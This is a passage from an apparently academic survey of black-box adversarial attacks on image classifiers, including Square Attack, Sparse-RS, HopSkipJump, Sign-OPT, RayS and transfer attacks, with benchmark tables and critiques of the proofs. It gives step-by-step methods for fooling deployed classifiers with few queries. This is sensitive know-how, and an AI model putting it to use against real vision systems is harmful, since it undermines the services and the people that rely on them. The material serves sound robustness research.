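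Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. A filter responds most strongly when a change covers its whole window. If an attacker changes 64 pixels in an 8 × 8 square, 36 positions of a 3 × 3 filter lie entirely inside the changed area. A 4 × 16 rectangle contains 28 such positions, and a line of 64 pixels contains none. But filters can't be the only reason, because Square Attack also works well on vision transformers, which mostly don't use them. Changing neighbouring pixels in the same way helps against any network whose gradients are smooth.

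The squares start large and shrink. Dashtbani and colleagues began with 5% of the pixels, or a square of about 50 × 50 in a 224 × 224 image. A large square can lower the margin quickly at first, when most of the perturbation is still random. Later, a large square would overwrite many pixels that already have a helpful sign, so smaller squares are more likely to lower the margin further.

**Sparse-RS**, by Croce and colleagues, applies the same idea to l0 budgets, where the attacker has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them. With a budget of 50 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of pixels. The attack works as follows:

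1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random colour in which every channel is either 0 or 1.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and replace them in the set with an equal number of pixels from elsewhere in the image.
3. Give the new pixels random colours of the same kind and query the classifier.
4. Keep the exchange if the margin falls, and otherwise return to the previous set.

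The number of pixels exchanged falls in stages, from a large share of the set to a small one. Croce and colleagues adjust this schedule to the query limit, so a run limited to 1,000 queries differs from the first 1,000 queries of a run limited to 10,000. To limit the number of changed coordinates rather than pixels, they treat the image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels.

### Staying within the budget

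Gradient methods usually take a step and then project the result, moving it to the nearest perturbation within the lp-norm limit. Random search can avoid projection by proposing only changes that keep the perturbation within that limit.

| Norm | Projection after a gradient step | Proposals in a random search |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Clip every change to between −ε and ε | Set changes to −ε or +ε |
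| l2 | If δ is too long, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂ | Add perpendicular steps up to norm ε, or reduce the change in one area to increase it in another |
| l1 | Shrink all changes equally, setting the smallest to zero, until the total is ε | Move part of the change from one coordinate to another |
| l0 | Keep the k largest changes | Exchange pixels within a set of size k |

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Under l∞, this narrows the interval allowed for each coordinate, so clipping to both limits gives the exact projection. For the l0 norm, projection is simple, but gradients are less useful because they describe the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, whereas an l0 attack may turn that pixel from black to white.

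In the experiments by Croce and colleagues, random search beat even white-box l0 attacks. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS brought the error rate of an ImageNet VGG network to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for the best white-box attack. (These rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack.) On a ResNet, the figures were 95.8% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every image it had originally classified correctly. It used an average of 171 queries per image but a median of only 25, so a few difficult images accounted for much of the total.

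### Recent comparisons

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare because networks, budgets and query limits vary. Dashtbani and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions, using the BlackboxBench implementations. The following results are for undefended networks, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter is an attack that estimates only the sign of each gradient entry.

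| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: success | Average queries | ResNet-50, ImageNet: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 347 | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| Bandit | 100% | 213 | 99.6% | 428 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 213 | 100% | 314 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 115 | 100% | 74 |

Almost every attack succeeded, so the attacks differed mainly in how many queries they used. On ImageNet, Bandit used 70% fewer queries than NES, and Square Attack used 95% fewer. NES needed four times as many queries on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but Dashtbani and colleagues also gave it twice as many samples per step on ImageNet and made each step half as long. Those settings alone could produce a fourfold increase, so the result is not good evidence that larger images are harder to attack. Square Attack needed fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet images have 49 times as many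 coordinates.

The average query counts include only successful attacks, so a method that fails on difficult images can look efficient. For example, Dashtbani and colleagues tested ZO-signSGD, another gradient-estimation method, on ResNet-18 with an l2 budget of 1. It averaged 694 queries, fewer than Square Attack's 830, but fooled the network on only 56% of images, compared with 98% for Square Attack.

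A lower query limit makes the differences in success rate clearer. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allowed only 1,000 queries with the same l∞ budget of 0.05. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack still succeeded on 99.5% of images, while Bandit fell to 87.1%. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the rates were 97.9% and 76.5%. Square Attack averaged 134 queries on ResNet-50 in their tests, almost twice the 74 in the other comparison. Differences in the images or the implementation are more likely causes than the lower limit, which should reduce the average by cutting off long runs. Small gaps between papers therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

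Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with the same budget and a limit of 2,500 queries. It succeeded on 98.4% of images for WideResNet-50 and 96.9% for RegNet-Y, but only 84.9% for MaxViT-T, which combines convolution with transformer layers. Networks without any added defence can therefore differ noticeably in resistance.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested attacks under other norms on ResNet-50, again with 10,000 queries. For l0 they used BruSLe, which replaces pixels with those of a fixed synthetic image and uses the results of earlier replacements to choose the next ones.

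| Budget | Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 5 | Square Attack | 98.5% | 1,264 |
| l2, 5 | Bandit | 99.5% | 2,308 |
| l0, 100 pixels | BruSLe | 100% | 425 |
| l0, 300 pixels | BruSLe | 100% | 160 |

The l2 attacks needed far more queries than the l∞ attacks, but their budget was also tighter. Changing every coordinate by 0.05, the l∞ budget, gives an l2 norm of about 19, almost four times the l2 budget of 5.

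All the l∞ results use a budget well above the customary one for ImageNet, which is 4/255, or about 0.016. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.1, Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 fell from 74 queries to 20. In the linear example with equal weights, the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient varies roughly with the inverse square of the budget, so halving the budget quadruples the number of queries. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, but its drop from 74 to 20 roughly fits this rule. If the rule also held for smaller budgets, an attack at 4/255 would need about ten times as many queries as one at 0.05. The low averages in the tables are therefore a poor guide to the number of queries needed at the customary budget.

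### Flat and rounded scores

All these methods depend on detecting changes in the margin. If a classifier returns 1.000 for the original class and 0.000 for every other class, nearby images may produce exactly the same scores. The gradient estimate is then zero, and random search rejects every candidate because none has a lower margin.

When a classifier rounds its scores, the smallest changes are lost first. Suppose it reports probabilities to three decimal places, and changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the margin by 0.00002. ZOO's two queries for that pixel will usually return the same scores. Changing a square of 5,000 coordinates by 0.1 each might typically move the margin by about 0.014, even if the individual effects have random signs and mostly cancel, and that change is still visible after rounding.

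An attacker who estimates gradients can use a larger h or σ, but this makes the estimate less accurate if the margin is curved. The error from finite differences vanishes as h approaches zero, as Chen and colleagues note, but only when the scores are exact. If the scores are rounded, making h smaller eventually makes the estimate useless, and deliberately adding randomness to the scores causes a similar problem.

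### Getting stuck

Random search can also reach a local minimum, where no available change lowers the margin even though a better perturbation exists. For example, two changes might lower the margin together when neither does alone. The margin may not reflect progress towards a wrong class while another wrong class scores higher, as in the two-pixel example.

A common way to escape local minima is to accept some changes that make the margin worse. Fu and colleagues tried this with Square Attack to get around defences that distort scores. On undefended networks, it made the attack much weaker. WideResNet-50 kept only 1.6% accuracy under the standard attack, but 36.4% when the attack accepted worse candidates with a fixed probability. With simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates less often as the search goes on, accuracy was 58.1%. Local minima were evidently not the main obstacle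 on these networks within 2,500 queries, and accepting worse candidates mostly undid progress.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes an attack harder in two ways. For some images, it removes every successful perturbation within the budget, so no search can succeed. For others, it makes the scores change more slowly as the image is perturbed, so the attacker needs a more accurate set of signs to lower the margin by the same amount.

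In the linear example, with weights of 0.1, an ε of 0.01 and a margin of 2, a gradient estimate from about 84 queries is enough on average. If the weights are ten times smaller, the attack requires 13% of the largest possible reduction in the margin instead of 1.3%, so the attacker needs about 8,400 queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the less sensitive classifier would look robust even though a successful perturbation exists.

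Random search can still test an adversarially trained network better than white-box attacks do, especially for sparse changes. Croce and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on l2 perturbations, allowing changes to 24 pixels. Its error rate was 85.7% under Sparse-RS and 68.7% under the strongest white-box attack they tried. When they allowed changes to only 24 coordinates, the rates were 63.4% and 52.9%. A network trained on l1 perturbations resisted this smaller change better, with an error rate of 38.3% under Sparse-RS. Croce and colleagues had expected this, because changing 24 coordinates gives an l1 norm close to the one used in training.

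Sparse-RS was also tested on ABS and Binary-ABS, two MNIST classifiers that run 50 steps of gradient descent for every prediction and repeat the process 1,000 times. Computing a gradient through this process takes too much computation even for an attacker who has the parameters, so earlier tests had used only black-box attacks. With 12 changed pixels, the strongest earlier attack on ABS produced an error rate of 31%, and a different attack produced 28% on Binary-ABS. Sparse-RS raised these rates to 55% and 51%, using five runs of 10,000 queries on each of 100 images.

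## Finding the perturbation from the predicted label alone

An attacker who sees only the top label learns the sign of the margin but not its size, so a query near the original image reveals very little. If one in a thousand small random changes to x would alter the label, testing one yields about 0.011 bits on average, because the label almost always stays the same. The attacker also can't tell which of two failed changes came closer to success. On the decision boundary, a small random step changes the label about half the time, so the same query yields about one bit.

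Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has a wrong label, however far it is from x, and move it towards x while keeping the label wrong. Such an image is easy to find when any wrong class will do. Brendel and colleagues draw random pixel values until the classifier assigns a different label, and other attacks blend x with more and more noise. Because the perturbation succeeds from the start, the attacker uses the remaining queries to shrink it, so researchers often report its size after a given number of queries.

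### Bisection

Suppose the starting image is at distance 10 from x. The attacker can bisect the line between them, continuing with the half nearer to x if the midpoint has a wrong label and with the farther half if it doesn't. After ten queries, the interval is 10/1,024 long, just under 0.01, and the attacker keeps the end with the wrong label.

Bisection finds a place where the label changes, but not always the nearest one. If the label is wrong between distances 3 and 4 and again beyond 8, a bisection between 0 and 10 gets the original label at 5 and 7.5 and ends at 8. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Sign-OPT* that bisection is reliable only within a small region, and that the general case needs a fine-grained search along the line first. Checking every 0.5 from x outwards would find the nearer region on the seventh query, but it could miss regions narrower than 0.5.

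Bisection finds the boundary along only one direction, and finding a good direction is the harder problem. According to Brendel and colleagues, searching along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks.

### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack changes direction by moving sideways at random. Each round has four steps:

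1. Take a short random step, then adjust the image so that its distance from x is the same as before.
2. Query the classifier. If the original label returns, undo the step and start again.
3. Otherwise, move slightly closer to x and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong.

If the boundary were flat, about half of the short sideways steps would keep the wrong label. A much lower share suggests the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, so the attack shortens them. It lengthens them when the share is close to half or higher. It adjusts the steps towards x in a similar way and has converged when these steps are almost zero.

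The Boundary Attack finds small perturbations. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, their median squared change per coordinate was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, while Carlini–Wagner ran the network 16,000 times and computed as many gradients. The Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a change that is hard to see.

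*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl et al., 2018) keeps the random walk but changes how it draws the sideways steps. It replaces independent random numbers with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics in which neighbouring pixels change together. It also multiplies each pixel's step by the current difference between the attacked image and x, so pixels that already match x hardly move. This avoids changes that the attack would have to undo later. The method can also tilt the steps towards the gradient of a surrogate model.

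They tested these biases with targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing 15,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if the l2 norm of its perturbation fell below 25.89.

| Bias in the sideways steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Image difference | 44% |
| Low frequency | 57% |
| Low frequency and image difference | 80% |
| Both, with a surrogate gradient | 85% |

A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, which may already resemble x in places. When a non-targeted attack starts from random noise, the starting image differs from x almost everywhere, so the image-difference bias would probably help less at first.

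### Estimating the direction of the boundary

The Boundary Attack discards every step that returns the original label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those steps too. Their attack repeats the following procedure:

1. Bisect between the current image and x to reach the boundary.
2. Add B short random steps to the boundary image, one at a time, and record the label after each.
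3. Average the steps, reversing those that gave the original label.
4. Move in the averaged direction, halving the distance until the label is wrong.

The average estimates the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. At a flat boundary, steps that give a wrong label point partly along the normal, and the others point partly the opposite way. Reversing the others makes every step point partly along the normal, and the sideways parts mostly cancel in the average. The method is the random-direction estimate used with scores, except that +1 or −1 replaces each measured slope. If bisection stops slightly to one side of the boundary, one of these two values becomes more common than the other. HopSkipJump subtracts the average of the +1s and −1s from each value to reduce the resulting noise.

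At an exactly flat boundary, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about 1/√(1 + πd/2B). For a 224 × 224 colour image and B = 100 queries, it is 0.021, compared with 0.018 for NES, which uses its 100 queries in pairs. The label-only attacker needs only one query per direction because it already knows that the margin is zero at the boundary. A label is therefore almost as useful as a score there, but the attacker first has to reach the boundary precisely.

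In 150,528 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only 0.0026 along the normal. If bisection left the image 0.01 from the boundary, nearly all steps of that length would end on the same side and get the same label. HopSkipJump therefore continues bisecting until the interval is d^(−3/2) times its original length, which takes 26 queries for an image of this size. Its random steps are also very short, 1/d of the distance to x. At a distance of 10, each step is about 0.00007 long, and rounding to whole-number pixels would erase it. An attacker who submits ordinary image files would need much longer steps, over which the boundary might curve.

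HopSkipJump also has an l∞ version, which uses only the signs of the estimated normal and so moves every coordinate by the same amount. When returning towards x, it clips the largest changes, whereas the l2 version shrinks all changes in proportion. Halving the perturbation (0.4, 0.1) therefore gives (0.2, 0.1) in the l∞ version and (0.2, 0.05) in the l2 version.

Chen and colleagues compared non-targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50. OPT is an early ray-search attack, explained below. The last three columns give the median distance from x.

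| Norm | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| l2 | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| l2 | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| l∞ | 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.287 | 0.057 |
| l∞ | 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| l∞ | 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.248 | 0.007 |

After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median perturbation sizes were close to the usual budgets of 2 for l2 and 4/255 for l∞. The l∞ comparison with the Boundary Attack favours HopSkipJump, because Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack only for l2.

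Chen and colleagues prove that the l2 version converges to a stationary point, where the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. The proof assumes two classes, exact gradients, and a margin whose gradient changes gradually and, on the boundary, stays away from zero. It also requires the step size in round t to shrink in proportion to t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1, but the attack uses q = ½. Another theorem shows that, for an image exactly on the boundary, the average direction of the label-based estimate approaches the true normal as the random steps shrink to zero, again if the margin's gradient changes gradually. Neither theorem proves that the complete attack, with its limited number of noisy labels, finds the nearest point on the boundary.

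*Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) points out that even a perfectly estimated normal is not the best direction to move in. Suppose x is at (0, 0), the boundary is the horizontal line at height 1, and the search has reached (3, 1), at distance 3.16 from x. A step of length 1 along the normal leads to (3, 2), and the line from there back to x crosses the boundary at distance 1.80. A step of the same length to (2.4, 1.8) gives a crossing at distance 1.67. The best endpoint is the point where a line from x is tangent to the circle of possible endpoints, which here is (2.4, 1.8).

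The improvement is often small in practice. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran non-targeted attacks on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network. After 10,000 queries, the mean l2 distance was 11.69 for the tangent method and 11.65 for HopSkipJump. Errors in the estimated normal may matter more than the choice of angle.

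### Measuring the distance along a ray

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), which introduced OPT, reformulates the problem as a search over directions. For a direction v, let

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 at which x + r·v/‖v‖₂ has a wrong label.

If no such r exists, g(v) is infinite. The label is a step function of the image, but g usually changes gradually as v turns, and the attacker can measure g(v) by searching along the ray. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimum l2 norm of an adversarial perturbation.

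For the four-pixel linear classifier with w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and a margin of 0.9, subtracting r·v from the image, where v is a unit vector, lowers the margin by r(w·v). The margin therefore reaches zero at r = g(v) = 0.9/(w·v). Along the first axis, g is 0.9/4 = 0.225. Along w, the unit vector is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and g is 0.9/5 = 0.18, which is the l2 minimum. An attacker who doesn't know w can reach this minimum by starting with the first axis and repeatedly turning v in whichever direction lowers g.

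OPT estimates the slope of g from differences between its values. Each value needs its own bisection, so an attack takes about 20,000 queries per image. Sign-OPT, by Cheng and colleagues, uses one query to find out whether a small change in direction makes g larger or smaller. The attacker tests the new direction at the current distance, r = g(v). A wrong label means that the boundary is no farther away than before, and the original label suggests that it is farther.

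In the four-pixel example, r is 0.225 along the first axis. Turning to (1, 0.1, 0, 0) and moving the same distance lowers the margin by 0.940, which is more than 0.9, so the label changes and the new direction is better. Turning to (1, −0.1, 0, 0) lowers the margin by only 0.851, so the label stays the same. Sign-OPT tries many random turns, adds together those that seem to raise g, and subtracts the rest. It then moves v opposite to this sum and measures g again. Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT consistently needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

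They also prove a convergence result, assuming that the gradient of g is bounded and changes gradually, and that the noise in the estimate is symmetric with a single peak. After T rounds with Q random turns each, the expected size of the gradient is of order √(d/T) + d/√Q. More rounds reduce only the first term. The second term is small only if Q is much larger than d², which is about 23 billion for a 224 × 224 colour image. The theorem therefore does little to help predict what an attack with a realistic number of queries will achieve.

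### Accelerated ray search

Xu and colleagues minimise the same function with Nesterov's acceleration, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a momentum vector built up from earlier moves. In each round, it combines this vector with the current direction to get a look-ahead direction, then uses single-query tests there to find a promising way to turn. It then measures g to find the slope along that turn, and updates both the current direction and the momentum.

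A variant called PARS-OPT also uses surrogate models. It finds the surrogate's boundary along the current ray, computes the surrogate's gradient there, and measures how g changes in that direction on the target model. If g barely changes, the surrogate's gradient has little influence on the next step.

The following results are mean l2 distances in non-targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Swin is a vision transformer, and Prior-OPT is an earlier ray search that uses surrogates without acceleration.

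| Attack | Additional help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT | Smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT | Two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | Two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

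Acceleration alone helped on Swin, but on Inception-v4 ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Drawing the random turns from a smaller space of 56 × 56 colour patterns made a much larger difference on both networks. When both attacks used the same two surrogates, acceleration reduced the final distance by 34% on Swin but only 2% on Inception-v4.

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method approaches the minimum at a rate of 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex. But g depends only on the direction of v, not its length, so it can't be convex unless it is constant. In the four-pixel example, g is 0.225 at ten times the unit vector along the first axis and 0.18 at the unit vector along w. If g were convex, its value at their midpoint would be at most the average, 0.2025. But the midpoint still points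 mostly along the first axis, and g is 0.216 there. The assumption therefore fails even for a linear classifier, so only the experiments support the claim of acceleration.

### Searching over signs

Like Square Attack, a label-only attack with an l∞ limit can change every coordinate by the same amount and search only over the signs. Each entry of the direction is then +1 or −1, and r is the size of the change to each coordinate. In the four-pixel example, darkening all the pixels reaches the boundary at r = 0.1, the l∞ minimum, while darkening the first two and brightening the other two reaches it only at r = 0.9/3 = 0.3.

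*RayS* (Chen, 2020) proposed a search of this kind. It starts with +1 everywhere, flips the signs in half of the image, and keeps the flip if the boundary is now closer. It does the same with the other half, then with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. In the example, if the search had reached the direction that brightens the last two pixels, flipping that half would immediately give the best perturbation. RayS doesn't need to estimate a gradient. On some defended models, accuracy under RayS was up to 28 percentage points lower than under PGD, a standard gradient attack, so testing with PGD alone had made them look more robust than they were.

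Testing whole blocks is essential because there are so many sign vectors. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for independent random sign vectors. If a constant in the bound equals 1, an attacker needs about 15 trillion samples for a 50% chance of finding a sign vector whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1 for a CIFAR-10 image.

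DPAttack starts with a better sign vector than RayS does. It divides the image into blocks and calculates how strongly each spatial frequency varies across them. It then draws noise with the same variances and keeps only the signs. This step needs no queries. On a ResNet-50, the decision boundary was an average l∞ distance of 0.078 away in this direction, compared with 0.315 for uniform noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting vector.

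DPAttack then refines the vector by flipping groups of signs, where each group is a run of identical signs in the starting vector. With 8 × 8 blocks, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 such groups, compared with 150,528 coordinates. RayS divides the image into equal parts regardless of the sign pattern, which can combine helpful and harmful changes in one part.

Liu and colleagues compared non-targeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and an l∞ budget of 0.05. These included ADBA, which modifies RayS to compare two flips at a time, and TtBA, an attack from 2025. They describe TtBA as a successor to HopSkipJump that uses a "two-third" rule to combine the current direction with the estimated normal, and checks the boundary's curvature to escape local minima. The table shows success rates.

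| Query limit | HopSkipJump | TtBA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 32.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

HopSkipJump's result is suspiciously low. In Chen and colleagues' test, its median l∞ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so it must have met a budget of 0.05 on more than half of the images. Different images or network weights could explain part of the gap, but Liu and colleagues may also have used unsuitable settings. Similar caution applies to the comparison with TtBA, because it comes from a rival paper and an l∞ budget suits attacks that search over signs.

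With a limit of 3,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on all 200 images, using an average of 180 queries and a median of 39. The score-based Square Attack averaged 74 queries in one of the earlier comparisons with this budget and type of network, and 134 in the other. At this fairly generous budget, hiding the scores may therefore no longer raise the number of queries much.

The new starting vector did not help by itself. On a vision transformer with a limit of 500 queries, when the search used ADBA's equal parts, the success rate was 75.5% with either the new vector or a vector of all +1s. Combining the new vector with the new grouping raised the rate to 85.5%. DPAttack's advantage was smaller on adversarially trained networks. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images and RayS on 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.0% and 20.5%, a difference of one image.

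Liu and colleagues' guarantees concern agreement with the signs of the gradient. For RayS, they assume that the gradient is bounded, and the bound they derive is useful only if the total error from choosing blocks stays small. The new starting vector agrees with the true signs more often than chance if the gradient sufficiently resembles random Gaussian noise whose frequencies vary in a similar way to the image's. The proof that grouping is more efficient assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent patches and that the starting vector already agrees with them slightly. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, Liu and colleagues measured an average patch size of about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. They argue that equal division works especially badly on such small patches.

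*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts RayS's search over signs to targeted attacks and concentrates on finding a first direction that reaches the chosen class.

### Curved and disconnected boundaries

All these methods can stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest. In the earlier two-pixel example, the border with class B was 0.4 away along x₁, and the border with class C was 0.12 away along x₂. Suppose an attack starts from (0.9, 0.2), which the classifier assigns to B. Bisection towards the original image at (0.2, 0.2) ends at (0.6, 0.2), on B's border. The normal there points straight away from the original image, so HopSkipJump moves away from the image along the normal and then returns to the same point. The Boundary Attack's short sideways steps all lead back into the original class.

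Ray search gets stuck there too. As v turns away from the x₁ axis, g first rises above 0.4, and it falls below 0.4 only after a turn of more than 17 degrees, when the ray reaches C's border first. A search that tries only smaller turns therefore finds no improvement. g also has a sharp corner where the nearest wrong class changes from B to C, so the smoothness assumption fails there as well. A different difficulty can arise if the boundary curves around x at a nearly constant distance, because g then hardly changes with direction and small errors can hide which way it falls.

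When the wrong-label region has separate parts, g can jump. A ray that passes through a small region at distance 3 has g = 3, but a neighbouring ray that just misses it might first meet a wrong label at distance 8. Sign-OPT's one-query test can also give the wrong answer. A wrong label at distance r proves g is at most r, but the original label doesn't prove g is larger, because the ray may have passed through a wrong-label region closer to x.

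Restarting from different images can help, but it splits the query budget among the runs. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image and classifier, the runs ended at essentially two perturbations of similar size. The random start and steps determined which pixels changed most.

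## Using a surrogate model

An attacker who can make few or no queries to the unseen classifier, the target model, can compute the perturbation on a surrogate and then use it against the target. This works because perturbations often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another. The attacker has the surrogate's parameters, so they can compute its gradients without querying the target.

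If m_s is the surrogate's margin and m_t the target model's, the attacker solves

minimise m_s(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

and hopes that m_t(x + δ) is below zero. The target model appears nowhere in this problem. Even a perfect solution can therefore leave its label unchanged.

Suppose the target model is the four-pixel classifier from earlier, with w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and a margin of 0.9, and the surrogate's weights are (1, −2, 2, −4). Under l1, the attacker brightens only the fourth pixel, which raises the target's margin. Under l2, the attacker changes the pixels in proportion to the surrogate's weights, and the target's margin stays the same because 4 − 4 + 4 − 4 = 0. Under l∞, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two. The target's label then changes at a budget of 0.3, three times the smallest budget that could change it.

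When images have many pixels, a perturbation can transfer even if the surrogate only slightly resembles the target. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of ±0.1 and an l∞ budget of 0.01, a perturbation computed from a surrogate with 51% of the weight signs correct lowers the target's margin by about 3.

### Training a substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues showed how to make a surrogate without a labelled training set. The attacker submits synthetic images to the target model and trains a "substitute" network on the labels it returns. The attacker then uses the substitute's derivatives to alter these images in directions that quickly change the substitute's output. Repeatedly querying the target on the altered images and retraining the substitute brings its decision boundary closer to the target's.

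*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier. It also made the attack more efficient by using logistic regression, a linear model, as the substitute and by querying only a random sample of the new inputs. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can use it on any number of images without further queries.

Large models are harder to imitate. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in an early non-targeted attack on a commercial service, the researchers had themselves trained the model they attacked, using small datasets such as MNIST. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimates that only a handful of companies could train a substitute for the language model GPT-3. ImageNet experiments usually avoid the problem by using a public network as the surrogate. That network has often been trained on the same photographs as the target,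 which a real attacker could not count on.

### Momentum

Following the surrogate's gradient for many steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) compared transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an l∞ budget of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, one large gradient step fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on 36.5%.

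MI-FGSM, a widely used l∞ attack, reduces this overfitting with momentum, a running total of past gradients. It starts with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0 and repeats

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})).

L is the surrogate's cross-entropy for the original class, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image. The attacker wants to increase L. Dividing the gradient by its l1 norm stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Each coordinate then moves up or down by α, and clipping keeps it within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. Wang and colleagues used ten steps with α = 1.6/255, so a coordinate that always moves in the same direction moves 16/255 in total, which equals the budget ε.

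For example, if μ = 1 and one coordinate's scaled gradients are 3, −1 and 2, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4. The coordinate moves up three times, whereas without momentum it would move up, down and up. Momentum thus prevents a brief reversal that may be peculiar to the surrogate.

### Transformed images and several surrogates

The attacker can also replace L(x) with its average over randomly resized, shifted or rotated copies of the image. A perturbation that depends on how the surrogate's filters line up with particular pixels does badly on this average, so the search tends to find perturbations that still work after these changes. An ensemble attack similarly averages the losses, scores or probabilities of several surrogates.

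The success rates below come from Wang and colleagues. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and every method below the second row builds on momentum or includes transformations.

| Surrogate and method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one step | 49.2% (surrogate) | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50, ten steps | 99.6% (surrogate) | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, momentum | 99.9% (surrogate) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
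| ResNet-50, momentum and random resizing | 98.7% (surrogate) | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Four convolutional networks, momentum | 99.4% (surrogate) | 100% (surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 99.8% (surrogate) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations. Its results show that a single convolutional surrogate can be enough to fool transformers, at least with this large budget. However, many recent methods compute gradients on many copies of each image, and Wang and colleagues recommend reporting this extra computation.

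Transformations do not always help. Smoothing the gradient to imitate shifted images lowered the attack success rate on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%, although it more than doubled the rate against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ensembles with adaptive weights or other adjustments to the gradients beat simple averaging, but their results barely support this. Of the four methods they cite, only one had a higher average success rate than the simple ensemble (67.1% against 66.8%). Using more varied surrogates may help more than adjusting the gradients. MBA, which samples many versions of the surrogates' weights, raised success on ViT from 32.2% to 53.7%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) instead mixes convolutional networks with transformers, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) modifies the surrogates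 because the original networks may not be the best ones to attack.

### Targeted and non-targeted transfer

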